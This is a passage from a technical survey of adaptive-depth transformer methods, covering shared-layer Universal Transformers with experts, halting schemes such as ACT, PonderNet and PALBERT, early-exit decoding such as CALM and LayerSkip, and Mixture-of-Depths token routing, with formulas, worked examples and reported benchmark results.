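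Weight sharing is a disadvantage on tasks that depend on stored knowledge, because a model that repeats one layer can match a standard model's parameter count only by making that layer much bigger. By the count used earlier, a model with 24 distinct layers has 288*d*² parameters and does 288*d*² multiplications per token. A single layer with 288*d*² parameters, run 24 times, does 6,912*d*² multiplications per token. More generally, a standard model with *L* layers of *P* parameters each does work proportional to *LP*, while a Universal Transformer with the same parameter count and depth does work proportional to *L*²*P*.

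Tan and colleagues addressed this with a mixture of experts. They divided the shared layer into many small networks, called experts, and a learned router chose a few of them for each token at each step. Adding experts adds parameters without adding much arithmetic. Their Sparse Universal Transformer did this for both attention and the feedforward network. On English-to-German translation, with operations in millions, they report:

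| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, base | 65 | 604 | 27.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 64 | 1,998 | 29.3 |
| Sparse Universal Transformer | 66 | 787 | 29.2 |
| Standard transformer, big | 210 | 2,090 | 29.3 |
| Universal Transformer, larger | 105 | 3,707 | 29.6 |
| Sparse Universal Transformer, larger | 110 | 787 | 29.4 |

Using sparse experts removed about 60% of the operations in the smaller model and almost 80% in the larger one, and lowered BLEU by 0.1 to 0.2. The smaller sparse model still used more operations than a standard transformer of its size, but it matched one with three times as many parameters.

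This model also had a new halting mechanism, which treats the head's outputs as probabilities of stopping, as *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* does. Removing it lowered the translation score only from 29.2 to 29.1. The mechanism helped slightly more on a test of turning English questions into database queries with unfamiliar combinations of parts, where removing it lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.9%. On logic problems, the average number of steps rose with the number of operators.

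The researchers could also lower the halting threshold after training. By their estimate, this could save about 20% of the steps on the database task with no loss of accuracy, and about half with a 0.2% loss. In translation, where most tokens used nearly all the steps, it saved 9%. They counted the steps a model could skip but did not measure its running time.

Translation models are small and perform a narrow task. Performance in language modelling depends more on the number of parameters, and Csordás, Irie and colleagues (2024), in *MoEUT*, knew of no earlier shared-layer model that was competitive at it. Their model also uses experts for attention and the feedforward network, but has no halting head. They made two further changes to suit the repeated use of layers.

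First, they repeated a group of two to four distinct layers instead of a single layer. A model with layers A and B runs them in the order ABABAB. They expected this to help because a single layer would need a very large number of experts, and because some operations that transformers learn take two consecutive layers. In a 244-million-parameter model, groups of two worked best. The order AAABBB was almost as bad as repeating a single layer, although it uses each layer as often as ABABAB does.

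The second change concerns normalization. In most modern transformers, each layer adds its output to a running sum that is not rescaled until the end. The sum grows with depth, so later layers have to produce larger outputs to have the same effect. Separate layers can learn different output sizes, but a shared layer cannot easily. The original Universal Transformer avoided this problem by normalizing the whole sum after each part of a step, which makes deep networks harder to train. MoEUT normalizes only the inputs to a few operations, such as scoring keys and choosing experts. The main path has no normalization, so a larger input produces a larger output.

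MoEUT slightly outperformed standard transformers with the same number of parameters at every size from 44 million to about a billion. At the largest size, its perplexity was 10.90, compared with 11.15 for the standard transformer, and it used less arithmetic. Training nevertheless took 1.5 to 2 times as long, which the researchers attribute to unoptimized code for the experts.

The comparison with a standard transformer does not show how much of the gain comes from sharing and how much from the experts. Csordás and colleagues tested a similar mixture-of-experts model without sharing and found it clearly worse than MoEUT. But *MoRE* (Qiu, Acikalin and colleagues, 2026) compared MoEUT with a stronger unshared design, taken from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and found MoEUT worse at all three sizes, with parameters and arithmetic roughly matched. At 1.15 billion parameters, MoEUT's perplexity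 was 12.78, against 11.88 for the unshared model.

The two designs differ in many ways besides sharing, so this does not show that sharing itself is harmful. Qiu and colleagues' own model keeps separate attention layers and routers but shares experts between pairs of neighbouring layers. Its perplexity was slightly lower still, at 11.75. Sharing some parameters therefore seems to help ordinary language modelling a little, but no fully shared model has yet beaten the best unshared one in a matched comparison of this kind.

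Sharing layers has a much larger effect on puzzles. In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on ARC-AGI 1, where each puzzle requires inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A model that ran four layers eight times solved 40.0% of the puzzles on its first attempt. A model with 32 distinct layers of the same width solved only 23.75%, although it did the same amount of arithmetic and had eight times as many layer parameters. The researchers credit the repetition itself, which suits problems that call for repeated refinement. Having fewer parameters may also have helped by reducing overfitting, since there was so little training data.

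### Halting in later versions

When Csordás and colleagues trained the Sparse Universal Transformer as a language model, it did far worse than a standard transformer. They traced most of the gap to its halting mechanism. Removing that mechanism improved the results greatly, but the model still did worse than the standard transformer.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, identify several weaknesses of halting position by position. One is that halting is permanent. In an expression such as 4 × (5 + 6) − 7, the model may need to update the states of the 4 and the 7 after it has worked out the brackets, but it can't if those positions have already halted. The model also gains little from halting some positions early, since it has to keep running until the last one halts. Finally, because halting is decided separately at each position,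 a long input offers many chances for one of them to stop too early.

Their alternative makes a single decision for the whole input, based on the average of all the hidden states before and after a step. A gate at each position controls how much of the old state to keep, so that a position can wait without halting. They tested it on ListOps, which consists of nested operations such as taking the maximum of a list that contains another list. On test problems similar to those in training, the results were:

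| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 73.0 |
| Universal Transformer, halting per position | 65.8 |
| Gated version, one decision for the whole input | 83.2 |
| Gated version, halting per position | 58.9 |
| One decision for the whole input, no gate | 59.1 |

The gate and the shared decision evidently work only together. The improvement did not extend to much longer lists of 900 to 1,000 symbols, where every model in the table scored about 10%, roughly the accuracy of guessing a digit. The gated model was also less accurate than a standard transformer on a memory task with many distractions, and it did no better on a set of longer and more realistic tasks.

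The study also measured time, which few papers on halting do. The halting calculations made each step about 30% slower. With a cap of 20 steps, a pass through the training data took 4 minutes 53 seconds with halting and 4 minutes 40 seconds without, so stopping early didn't quite make up for the slower steps. With a cap of 40, a pass took 5 minutes 4 seconds with halting and 9 minutes 4 seconds without. Halting therefore saved time when the cap was much higher than most inputs needed. A lower cap would also save time, but choosing one requires knowing in advance how many steps are enough.

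Sapunov's work suggests that some halting failures come from the halting head's initial outputs. He trained a single-layer Universal Transformer with a cap of 18 steps on very hard Sudoku puzzles. When the initial outputs were around 0.5, tokens at first halted after two steps, and most runs never learned to use many more. Only 4 of 13 runs solved more than a fifth of the puzzles. Graves's setting, with initial outputs around 0.73, makes tokens halt even sooner. Sapunov instead set the outputs to about 0.05, much as Figurnov and colleagues had for image networks, so the model started out using all 18 steps.

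The model also needed at least eight extra positions that serve as working memory and do not correspond to any square of the puzzle. Without them, it solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, no matter how the head started. Other repeated networks solve such puzzles without these positions, so the requirement is probably specific to this small design.

With 16 memory positions and no penalty on steps, the halting model solved 56.9% of the puzzles, and its three runs differed by only about a percentage point. A model that always ran 18 steps and used only the last state averaged 53.4%, with runs ranging from 44.9% to 63.4%. Adapting the number of steps is unlikely to explain the difference, because the halting model also used nearly all 18. Sapunov attributes its consistency to averaging over the steps.

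Phasing in a small ponder cost over the first 20,000 training updates reduced the average number of steps by about a third, to 11.4, and accuracy stayed at 57.0%. In one run with the same penalty at full strength from the start, the model stopped after 3.7 steps on average and solved 3.8% of the puzzles.

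## PonderNet: halting as a probability distribution

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell presented *PonderNet* at a machine learning workshop in 2021. PonderNet keeps the halting head of Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) but treats each output as the probability of stopping at the current step, given that the network has not already stopped. ACT instead adds the outputs together until they reach a threshold. Some looped language models from 2025 and 2026 use PonderNet's definition.

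Graves had already tried this definition and found that his networks learned to exploit it. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov had also used it for images, replacing random choices with smooth approximations. PonderNet needs no such approximation because its training scores the prediction at every possible stopping step.

### From head outputs to probabilities

Let λ(*n*) be the head's output at step *n*. The network can stop at step *n* only if it did not stop at any earlier step, so the probability of stopping there is

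*p*(*n*) = λ(*n*) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(*n* − 1))

If there is a cap, the last allowed step gets all the probability that remains. In the parity example used for ACT, the head outputs were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. With a cap of four steps, the two methods treat these outputs as follows:

| Step | Head output | Chance of reaching the step | Chance of stopping there | Weight in ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
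| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 4 | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | not run |

The expected number of steps is 0.3 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.14 × 3 + 0.21 × 4 = 2.26. With the same head outputs, ACT always runs three steps. Because PonderNet multiplies the probabilities of continuing instead of adding up the outputs, the same values can lead to much longer runs. If every head output were 0.4, ACT would always stop at step 3, whereas PonderNet without a cap would have a 1% chance of continuing after nine steps.

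After each step, the trained network stops at random with probability λ(*n*) and returns that step's prediction as its answer. Over many runs, the average number of steps actually run (the realised steps) matches the expected number.

### Scoring each step's own prediction

Whereas ACT computes one loss for the averaged output, PonderNet computes a loss *L*(*n*) for the prediction at each step and then averages the losses:

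total loss = *p*(1)*L*(1) + … + *p*(*N*)*L*(*N*) + β × KL

Here *N* is the cap, and the last term, explained below, measures how far the halting distribution is from a fixed one.

The earlier example had scores of −1, 1 and 4 at the first three steps, where a positive score means "odd". Suppose "odd" is correct and the score stays at 4 at the fourth step.

| Step | Score | Loss | Chance of stopping | Chance × loss |
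|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.3 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.35 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.21 | 0.004 |

The expected loss is about 0.51, and more than three quarters of it comes from the wrong answer at step 1. In ACT, the good score at step 3 partly made up for the bad one at step 1, and the loss was 0.31.

This also removes the benefit of inflating a late step's output, a trick Graves's networks learned. In PonderNet, raising the score at step 4 from 4 to 400 would lower the expected loss by only 0.004, because a prediction's loss cannot fall below zero and step 4 carries only 21% of the weight.

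The expected loss is a sum with a limited number of terms, and each term varies smoothly with the head outputs. Training can therefore calculate its gradient exactly. For any step before the cap, the gradient with respect to the head output is

(chance of reaching step *n*) × (*L*(*n*) − expected loss if the network continues)

At step 1 in the example, stopping gives a loss of 1.313, while continuing gives 0.166 on average. The gradient is about 1.15, so gradient descent lowers λ(1) and makes stopping there less likely. At step 3 the gradient is zero, since another step would not improve the prediction. ACT's gradient, by contrast, does not account for the jumps in its ponder cost.

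The usual alternative is to sample a stopping step during training and make that choice more likely if it leads to a good result. This method, called REINFORCE, also gives the right gradient on average, but each estimate is noisy. Graves had avoided sampling because he expected the noise to build up over long sequences of decisions. Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020) used REINFORCE in *MEMO* for a network that looks up stored facts several times before answering. Each decision to stop or continue is a yes-or-no choice, so its variance is at most 1/4, which they found low enough for learning to succeed. Their network also learned from fewer examples than a version with ACT.

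To compute PonderNet's exact gradient, the network has to run every step up to the cap during training and make a prediction at each one. The gradient is exact only if the same cap applies at inference. If the network is allowed to run longer, the training loss is an approximation, which improves as more of the stopping probability falls within the cap.

Combining several PonderNet modules is harder still. An ACT module passes a single averaged state to the next module, so training compute grows linearly with the number of modules. A PonderNet module with four possible stopping steps can pass on any of four states, so a chain of three such modules has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths to score. The method is therefore easiest to use when one stopping decision covers the whole input.

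### The prior

The term KL in the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL = *p*(1) ln(*p*(1)/*q*(1)) + … + *p*(*N*) ln(*p*(*N*)/*q*(*N*))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Here *q* is the prior, a halting distribution fixed before training. PonderNet uses a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping, λₚ, is the same at every step the network reaches. Without a cap, the average number of steps under the prior is 1/λₚ, so λₚ = 0.2 corresponds to five steps. With a cap, the prior must also end at the cap.

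If λₚ is 0.5 and the cap is four, the prior is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The example distribution's divergence from this prior is about 0.09. The divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69, for a network that always stopped at step 1, and ln 8, or 2.08, for one that always stopped at step 4. The penalty discourages long runs most, but it also discourages always stopping at step 1, whereas ACT's ponder cost only pushes towards fewer steps.

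Banino, Balaguer and Blundell give several reasons for preferring a prior to a plain penalty on steps. The prior encourages the network to keep trying different stopping points during training, and it may make the repeated layer more robust, since many different steps must produce usable predictions. The divergence from the prior is also in the same units as the prediction loss, whereas ACT's τ must convert steps into units of error. But PonderNet has two settings to choose, β and λₚ, while ACT has one.

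### Tests on parity, stories and image pairs

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell used Graves's parity task and the same kind of small network. They set the cap to 20 for both methods and β to 0.01, and tried ten values of λₚ and 20 values of τ. The largest τ was 0.02, within the range where Graves's networks had done well.

PonderNet was more accurate than ACT on inputs like those used in training. The difference was much larger when the networks were trained on inputs with 1 to 48 elements and tested on inputs with 49 to 96. On the longer inputs, PonderNet's accuracy was nearly perfect, while ACT did no better than guessing.

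This is strong evidence that PonderNet outperforms ACT on this task, but it leaves open whether the network needs to vary its number of steps. Fojo and colleagues had found that two fixed steps were enough for parity on lists of 64 numbers, though they did not test longer inputs. Some of the advantage on longer inputs may instead come from training the network to answer at many different steps. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which repeat a block of layers, on binary addition. Randomly varying the number of steps during training made accuracy on longer inputs much more consistent across training runs.

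The parity network worked with a wide range of priors but failed at λₚ = 0.9, where the prior averages only 1.1 steps. A likely cause is that the network never learns to make useful predictions at later steps. A network that follows this prior stops at step 5 about once in 11,000 runs, so the prediction there has a correspondingly tiny weight in training. The penalty for taking more steps is probably not the direct cause. Even if the network always stopped at step 5, the divergence would be about 9.3, which adds only 0.09 to the loss when β is 0.01. The loss from guessing is 0.69, so solving the task would still give a much lower total loss.

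The next test was bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories that the Universal Transformer had already solved. With a small Universal Transformer and a cap of ten steps, PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the version that used ACT. The 0.29% is the best of ten runs by Dehghani and colleagues, which averaged 1.12%, while PonderNet's figure is an average over the five best settings in a search. The comparison therefore does not favor PonderNet, but both models made almost no errors, so there was little room for improvement.

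*PonderNet* also reports that its model took 1,658 steps to solve the 20 tasks and the Universal Transformer took 10,161, but it is unclear what these totals count. They cannot be averages per position, because PonderNet's cap was ten steps and Dehghani and colleagues measured averages of only 2.3 to 3.8 for the Universal Transformer. A sixfold reduction from those averages would leave less than one step per position, which is impossible. The totals must therefore count something else or come from models with different settings, and they do not establish that PonderNet did a sixth of the work on each question.

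The third test, paired associative inference, came from the MEMO study, which adapted it from neuroscience. The network receives a memory of 32 image pairs drawn from 16 sets of three. For a set of images A, B and C, the memory pairs A with B and B with C. The network then sees A and has to choose between C and an image from another set. A and C never appear together in the memory, so the network has to connect them through B. Direct questions, about two images from the same pair, check whether the network can look up a pair.

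| Model | A with B (%) | B with C (%) | A with C, by inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | 97.43 | 98.28 | 85.60 |
| MEMO | 99.82 | 99.76 | 98.26 |
| PonderNet | 98.01 | 97.43 | 97.86 |

PonderNet roughly matched MEMO, which Banino and colleagues had designed for this kind of problem. Its 12-point lead over the Universal Transformer is harder to interpret. The MEMO and Universal Transformer results both come from the MEMO study, and the Universal Transformer's is from a single run, while PonderNet's and MEMO's are averages over five settings. PonderNet's inference accuracy varied considerably between settings, with a standard deviation of 3.78 points. Its transformer also had an added memory, so the halting method was not the only difference.

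The MEMO study included harder versions with chains of four and five images. The Universal Transformer scored below 50% on the longest inferences in these versions, while MEMO scored 97% and 85%. PonderNet's test covered only the three-image version. All the networks tested were small, and none of the tests involved ordinary language modelling.

### Replacing the random stop with a threshold

Because PonderNet stops at random, the same input can get different answers on different runs. In the example above, the network would stop after step 1 and wrongly answer "even" 30% of the time, although its later steps give the right answer. Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *PALBERT*, argued that this randomness hurts performance and replaced it with a fixed exit rule, which turns the head's outputs into a decision to stop.

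Their rule, Q-exit, stops at the first step *n* where the stopping probabilities so far, *p*(1) + … + *p*(*n*), add up to more than a threshold *q*. The sums in the example are 0.3, 0.65, 0.79 and 1. With *q* = 0.5, the network always stops at step 2 and answers "odd", and with *q* = 0.7 it stops at step 3. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to the median of the halting distribution. Stopping at the mean or at the most probable step would also be consistent, but finding either requires the whole distribution, which the network has only after running every step.

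Balagansky and Gavrilov tested the rule on ALBERT, a language model that applies one shared layer 12 times and classifies text rather than generating it. They added a halting head to the pretrained model and trained the model further on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Three of these tasks are to judge whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a sentence is grammatical. The scores below are percentages of correct answers for the first two tasks and a correlation multiplied by 100 for the third.

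| Method | Film reviews | Implication | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, always 12 steps | 92.7 | 77.0 | 57.0 |
| PonderNet, random stop | 91.1 | 73.5 | 50.8 |
| PonderNet, average over all steps | 92.3 | 76.8 | 55.9 |
| PonderNet, threshold of 0.5 | 92.2 | 77.3 | 55.7 |
| PALBERT | 92.9 | 77.8 | 57.4 |

Stopping at the threshold instead of at random closed most of the gap in scores with ordinary ALBERT. It also did about as well as averaging the predictions of all 12 steps, which saves no computation. So the training had worked reasonably well, and the poor scores came mainly from how the network stopped.

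PALBERT combines the threshold with a larger halting head, which has three layers instead of one and its own learning rate. The head takes the hidden states from the current and previous steps as input, so it can detect whether they are still changing. These additions brought smaller gains, mostly within the variation between runs.

On the test sets of eight GLUE tasks, PALBERT averaged 80.6, compared with 77.2 for PonderNet with random stops, 80.3 for ordinary ALBERT, and 79.3 for PABEE, an early-exit method that stops when the predictions from several consecutive layers agree. But with RoBERTa, whose layers have separate parameters, the same approach averaged 82.1, lower than the 83.2 from running all the layers.

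Part of the benefit may come from the training rather than from stopping early. On film reviews, a PALBERT model with a threshold so high that it always ran to the last step still did better than ordinary ALBERT. Balagansky and Gavrilov attribute this to the training loss, which scores the predictions at every layer and so gives the model more tasks to learn from.

Lowering the threshold after training can trade accuracy for speed. Values below 0.5 made the model faster but often less accurate. Values above 0.5 also tended to reduce accuracy and often made the model run all 12 steps. A threshold of 0.5 worked best overall, though Balagansky and Gavrilov had no theoretical explanation for this.

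PALBERT was much more sensitive to the prior than the parity network. Its main experiments used λₚ = 0.1. At 0.08, the model did best on the implication task but almost always ran to the last step, so it saved little computation. Random stopping with a low λₚ had the opposite problem, because it would have stopped the model within the first ten steps in almost half of cases, even when the last step was the most probable one.

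This sensitivity may arise partly because Balagansky and Gavrilov set β to 0.5, 50 times the value in the PonderNet experiments, so the prior had much more influence. The tasks probably matter too. A parity network that stops too early can only guess, so the prediction loss easily outweighs the prior. On GLUE, ALBERT averaged 83.4 on the validation sets with nine steps and 84.0 with twelve, so the prediction loss does little to favor one late step over another. Balagansky and Gavrilov regarded the dependence on the prior as the method's main limitation, and suggested looking for a way to train the stopping decision without one.

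## Early exits and token routing

In PonderNet, the halting head's outputs determine both when the network stops and how much each step's prediction counts in training. In early-exit models, a separate test determines when to stop, and the weight of each layer's prediction in the training loss is chosen in advance. Token routing uses a scoring layer to choose which tokens go through a block and has no stopping test.

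Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2024. In tests from 2025 and 2026, early exit saved very little computation in most newer language models without special training, and it reduced accuracy in models with such training.

### An output layer after every block

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, built translation models that can predict the next word after any of the decoder's six blocks. An output layer follows each block, and the training loss is the average of the six prediction losses:

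loss = (*L*(1) + *L*(2) + … + *L*(6)) / 6

During this training, all the earlier words go through every block. In use, some of them will have stopped early, and the model copies their last state up to the blocks they skipped. Training with randomly chosen exits was meant to prepare the model for such copies, but it took longer and gave slightly worse translations, even when the model exited at random during testing. The extra output layers did not reduce translation quality. On German-to-English validation sentences, the model scored 36.2 BLEU at the sixth block, compared with 35.9 for an ordinary six-block decoder.

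The simplest exit test uses the model's confidence. If *p*(*n*, *w*) is the probability of word *w* according to the output layer after block *n*, the model stops at the first block where

max over *w* of *p*(*n*, *w*) > τ(*n*)

To set the thresholds τ(*n*), the researchers tried 10,000 random combinations and kept the ones with the highest BLEU at each level of computation.

Another exit test uses a small layer like a halting head, but the model stops as soon as a single output exceeds 0.5, without keeping a running total. The layer learns to pick a specific block, which in one version is the earliest block whose most probable word is correct. If no block gets the word right, the target is the first block, since more computation would not have helped.

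This version scored 34.7 on German-to-English test sentences, using an average of 1.42 blocks per word. An ordinary decoder that always ran six blocks scored 34.8, so this version came close with 76% fewer blocks. But the task hardly needed the extra depth, since an ordinary decoder with a single block scored 33.7. For English-to-French translation, with over 200 times as much training data, another version matched the ordinary decoder's 43.4 with 2.4 blocks, while the confidence test needed 2.5. Its exit layer learned to pick the block that gave the correct word the highest probability, with a penalty on later blocks.

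The confidence test requires a lot of computation because it runs the output layer after every block. The English-to-French model has a vocabulary of 44,000 and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so each test takes about 2 × 44,000 × 1,024, or 90 million, operations. A typical decoder block takes only about 30 million. Two and a half blocks with their tests therefore need roughly 300 million operations, more than the 270 million for all six blocks and one output layer. The trained exit layer needs only about 2,000 operations per test.

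### CALM: a threshold with a guarantee

These tests put no limit on how far the finished text may differ from the full model's. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed a method, CALM, for choosing a threshold that does. Their model stops at the first layer *i* where a confidence score *c*(*i*) is at least λ. They compared three scores:

- the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities
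- the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the previous layer's, which is close to 1 when the state has nearly stopped changing direction
- the output of a small classifier, trained to predict whether the current layer's top token matches the last layer's

An early mistake can affect more of the text than a late one, because all the later tokens build on it. CALM can therefore begin with a stricter threshold and relax it as the text gets longer. For token *t* of a text with at most *N* tokens, the threshold is

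λ(*t*) = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−*at*/*N*)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *a* controls how fast it falls.

To choose λ, the user sets a tolerance δ for the average difference from the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a probability ε of exceeding it. The software then runs *n* sample prompts with and without early exits. If the average difference at some threshold is *D*, and *D* is below δ, it calculates

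*p* = e^(−2*n*(δ − *D*)²)

Here *p* is an upper limit on the chance of measuring a difference as small as *D* if the true average were above δ. The software starts with a strict threshold and lowers it in steps until *p* exceeds ε, then returns to the previous threshold. With 1,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the measured difference can be at most 0.061. The experiments used a more powerful version of this formula, which permits earlier exits.

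The guarantee applies to the average over prompts of the same kind as the samples. The text generated for a single prompt can still differ a lot from the full model's, and the guarantee no longer holds if people use the model for other kinds of prompts.

Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on a version of Google's T5 model with eight decoder layers. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the results were:

| Task | Confidence score | Average layers | Decoder operations (full model = 1) | Estimated speed (full model = 1) |
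|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Probability gap | 5.73 | 2.27 | 1.41 |
| News summaries | Classifier | 7.16 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| Translation | Probability gap | 3.35 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Translation | Classifier | 5.50 | 0.94 | 2.05 |
| Answering questions | Probability gap | 1.65 | 0.32 | 1.63 |
| Answering questions | Classifier | 2.59 | 0.42 | 1.10 |

The probability gap allowed the earliest exits, but on summaries it more than doubled the number of operations. The model could still run faster, because the next layer can start while the output layer is still computing. The speeds are estimates from 200 examples and look rough, since skipping a tenth of the layers cannot by itself make a model 1.42 times as fast. Cosine similarity saved almost nothing on summaries and translation at this tolerance.

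A perfect test for when to stop would have saved far more computation. To measure this, the researchers stopped each token at the earliest layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. This is possible only in an experiment, because it requires running every layer. On summaries, the model then needed an average of 1.5 layers per token and lost almost no quality.

### LayerSkip: drafting with the early layers

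Language models trained without early exits settle on their predictions in later layers. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, examined one programming prompt with Llama 1 7B and found that a token needed about 23 of the model's 32 layers on average. Even a perfect test for when to exit, taking no time to run, would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The predictions also changed back and forth between layers. For one token, the model had the right answer at layer 7, lost it around layer 22 and recovered it a few layers later.

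LayerSkip changes the training in two ways. It skips layers at random, more often towards the end of the stack. In a model with *L* layers, counted from 0, the chance of skipping layer *l* is

*p*(*l*) = *p*(max) × (2^(*l*/(*L* − 1)) − 1)

With *p*(max) at 0.1, the probability of skipping a layer during training is zero for the first layer, about 4% in the middle and 10% for the last. The training loss also covers predictions from intermediate layers, all made with the model's single output layer.

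After this training, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text at its middle layer fell from 1,900 to 8.1, compared with 4.3 at the last layer. But small errors add up over a long text. On news summaries, stopping every token at layer 8 gave a ROUGE-2 score (overlap with a reference summary) of 0.012, compared with 0.079 for the ordinary full model.

LayerSkip therefore uses the early layers only to write a draft, a form of speculative decoding, in which a fast process proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together:

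1. The first *E* layers generate *d* tokens, one after another.
2. The remaining layers process all *d* tokens in a single pass, which gives the full model's own choice at each position.
3. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the full model's choice at that point, and starts the next draft from there.

If the software always picks the most probable token, the output is the same text the full model would produce on its own. The method does not reduce arithmetic, because every token in the output has been through all the layers and the work on rejected drafts is wasted. It saves time because checking 12 tokens together requires fetching each layer's parameters from memory only once.

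For example, drafting 12 tokens with 8 of 32 layers takes 12 × 8 = 96 layer fetches, and the check fetches the other 24 layers once each, for a total of 120. If the check accepts 8 drafted tokens and adds one of its own, ordinary generation would need 9 × 32 = 288 fetches for the same text, so the ideal speedup is 288 / 120 = 2.4. Elhoushi and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.86 with these settings on news summaries, where the check accepted 69% of drafted tokens. Across their generation tests with general-purpose models, speedups ranged from 1.34 to 2.16.

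The check corrects errors caused by exiting early, but not any loss of accuracy caused by the additional training. Llama 3 8B, run at full depth, dropped from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 2 7B lost only about two to three points on each.

### Early exit in newer models

Llama 3's middle layer started with much worse predictions than Llama 2's, with a perplexity of about 110,000 on Wikipedia text. Elhoushi and colleagues suspected that Llama 3's longer training was the cause. They trained a small model on increasing amounts of text and found that the last layer's predictions improved while the middle layer's got much worse.

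Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found a similar pattern in checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also measured how many layers several models could skip by stopping at the first layer whose output scores had a cosine similarity to the last layer's above a threshold. No real system could use this rule to skip layers, because it requires the last layer's output. For each model and test, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss in accuracy within 5 points.

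| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU (%) | Layers skipped on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26 | 4.48 |

Wei and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds, but a more lenient rule could probably skip more. Their rule compares all the output scores, whereas generation often needs only the top token to be right. This may partly explain why Elhoushi and colleagues found a possible saving of a quarter in Llama 1. The tests also used only 100 prompts each. Even so, the drop from about 5% to almost nothing between Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the same rule is strong evidence that newer models use their later layers more.

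The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose output scores come close to their final values early on. It is a mixture-of-experts model, although Wei and colleagues found in a separate comparison that such models suit early exit less well than ordinary transformers. They also found that early exit has more potential in larger models, particularly those with over 20 billion parameters, and less in instruction-tuned models, which include most models in public use.

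None of these models had early-exit training. With it, tokens can skip more layers, but the model loses accuracy. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) let tokens in a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B exit after layer 15 of 40, and set the threshold so that about half of them did, which removed about 31% of the layer passes. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.6% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 43.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, even when the model handled one request at a time.

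Liu and colleagues' software made LayerSkip models generate news summaries 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, with ROUGE-2 scores within 1.4 points of the full models'. A 1.4-point drop would be substantial, since the Llama 2 models in the LayerSkip tests scored only about 8 to 10 points on such summaries. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to current early-exit models, not to their software.

Confidence tests may be better suited to looped models. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) found in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that these tests often matched or beat learned gates in such models.

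### Mixture-of-Depths: a fixed number of places

With early exit, the cost of a text depends on how hard it turns out to be. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, instead set the cost before training. Each routed block has room for exactly *k* tokens of a text, and a scoring layer decides which ones get the places. If token *i* enters the block with hidden state *x*(*i*), its score is

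*r*(*i*) = *w* · *x*(*i*)

where *w* is learned. The *k* tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the others pass by on the residual connection:

new *x*(*i*) = *x*(*i*) + *r*(*i*) × *f*(*i*) for the top *k* tokens

new *x*(*i*) = *x*(*i*) for the rest

Here *f*(*i*) is the change that the block's attention and feedforward network compute. Multiplying it by the score lets gradient descent train *w*. If a larger share of the change would have improved the prediction, training raises the score.

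Suppose a text has eight tokens and *k* = 2. This made-up example follows one number in each token's hidden state:

| Token | Score | Before | Block's change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| river | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| rose | 0.4 | −0.6 | – | −0.6 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| bridge | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| collapsed | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
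| . | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |

The feedforward network processes two tokens instead of eight. Attention compares 2 × 2 = 4 pairs instead of 8 × 8 = 64, so "bridge" can take in information from "river" but not from the four other words before it. A token's score therefore affects later tokens too, and it may be worth processing an easy word so that a later word can attend to it.

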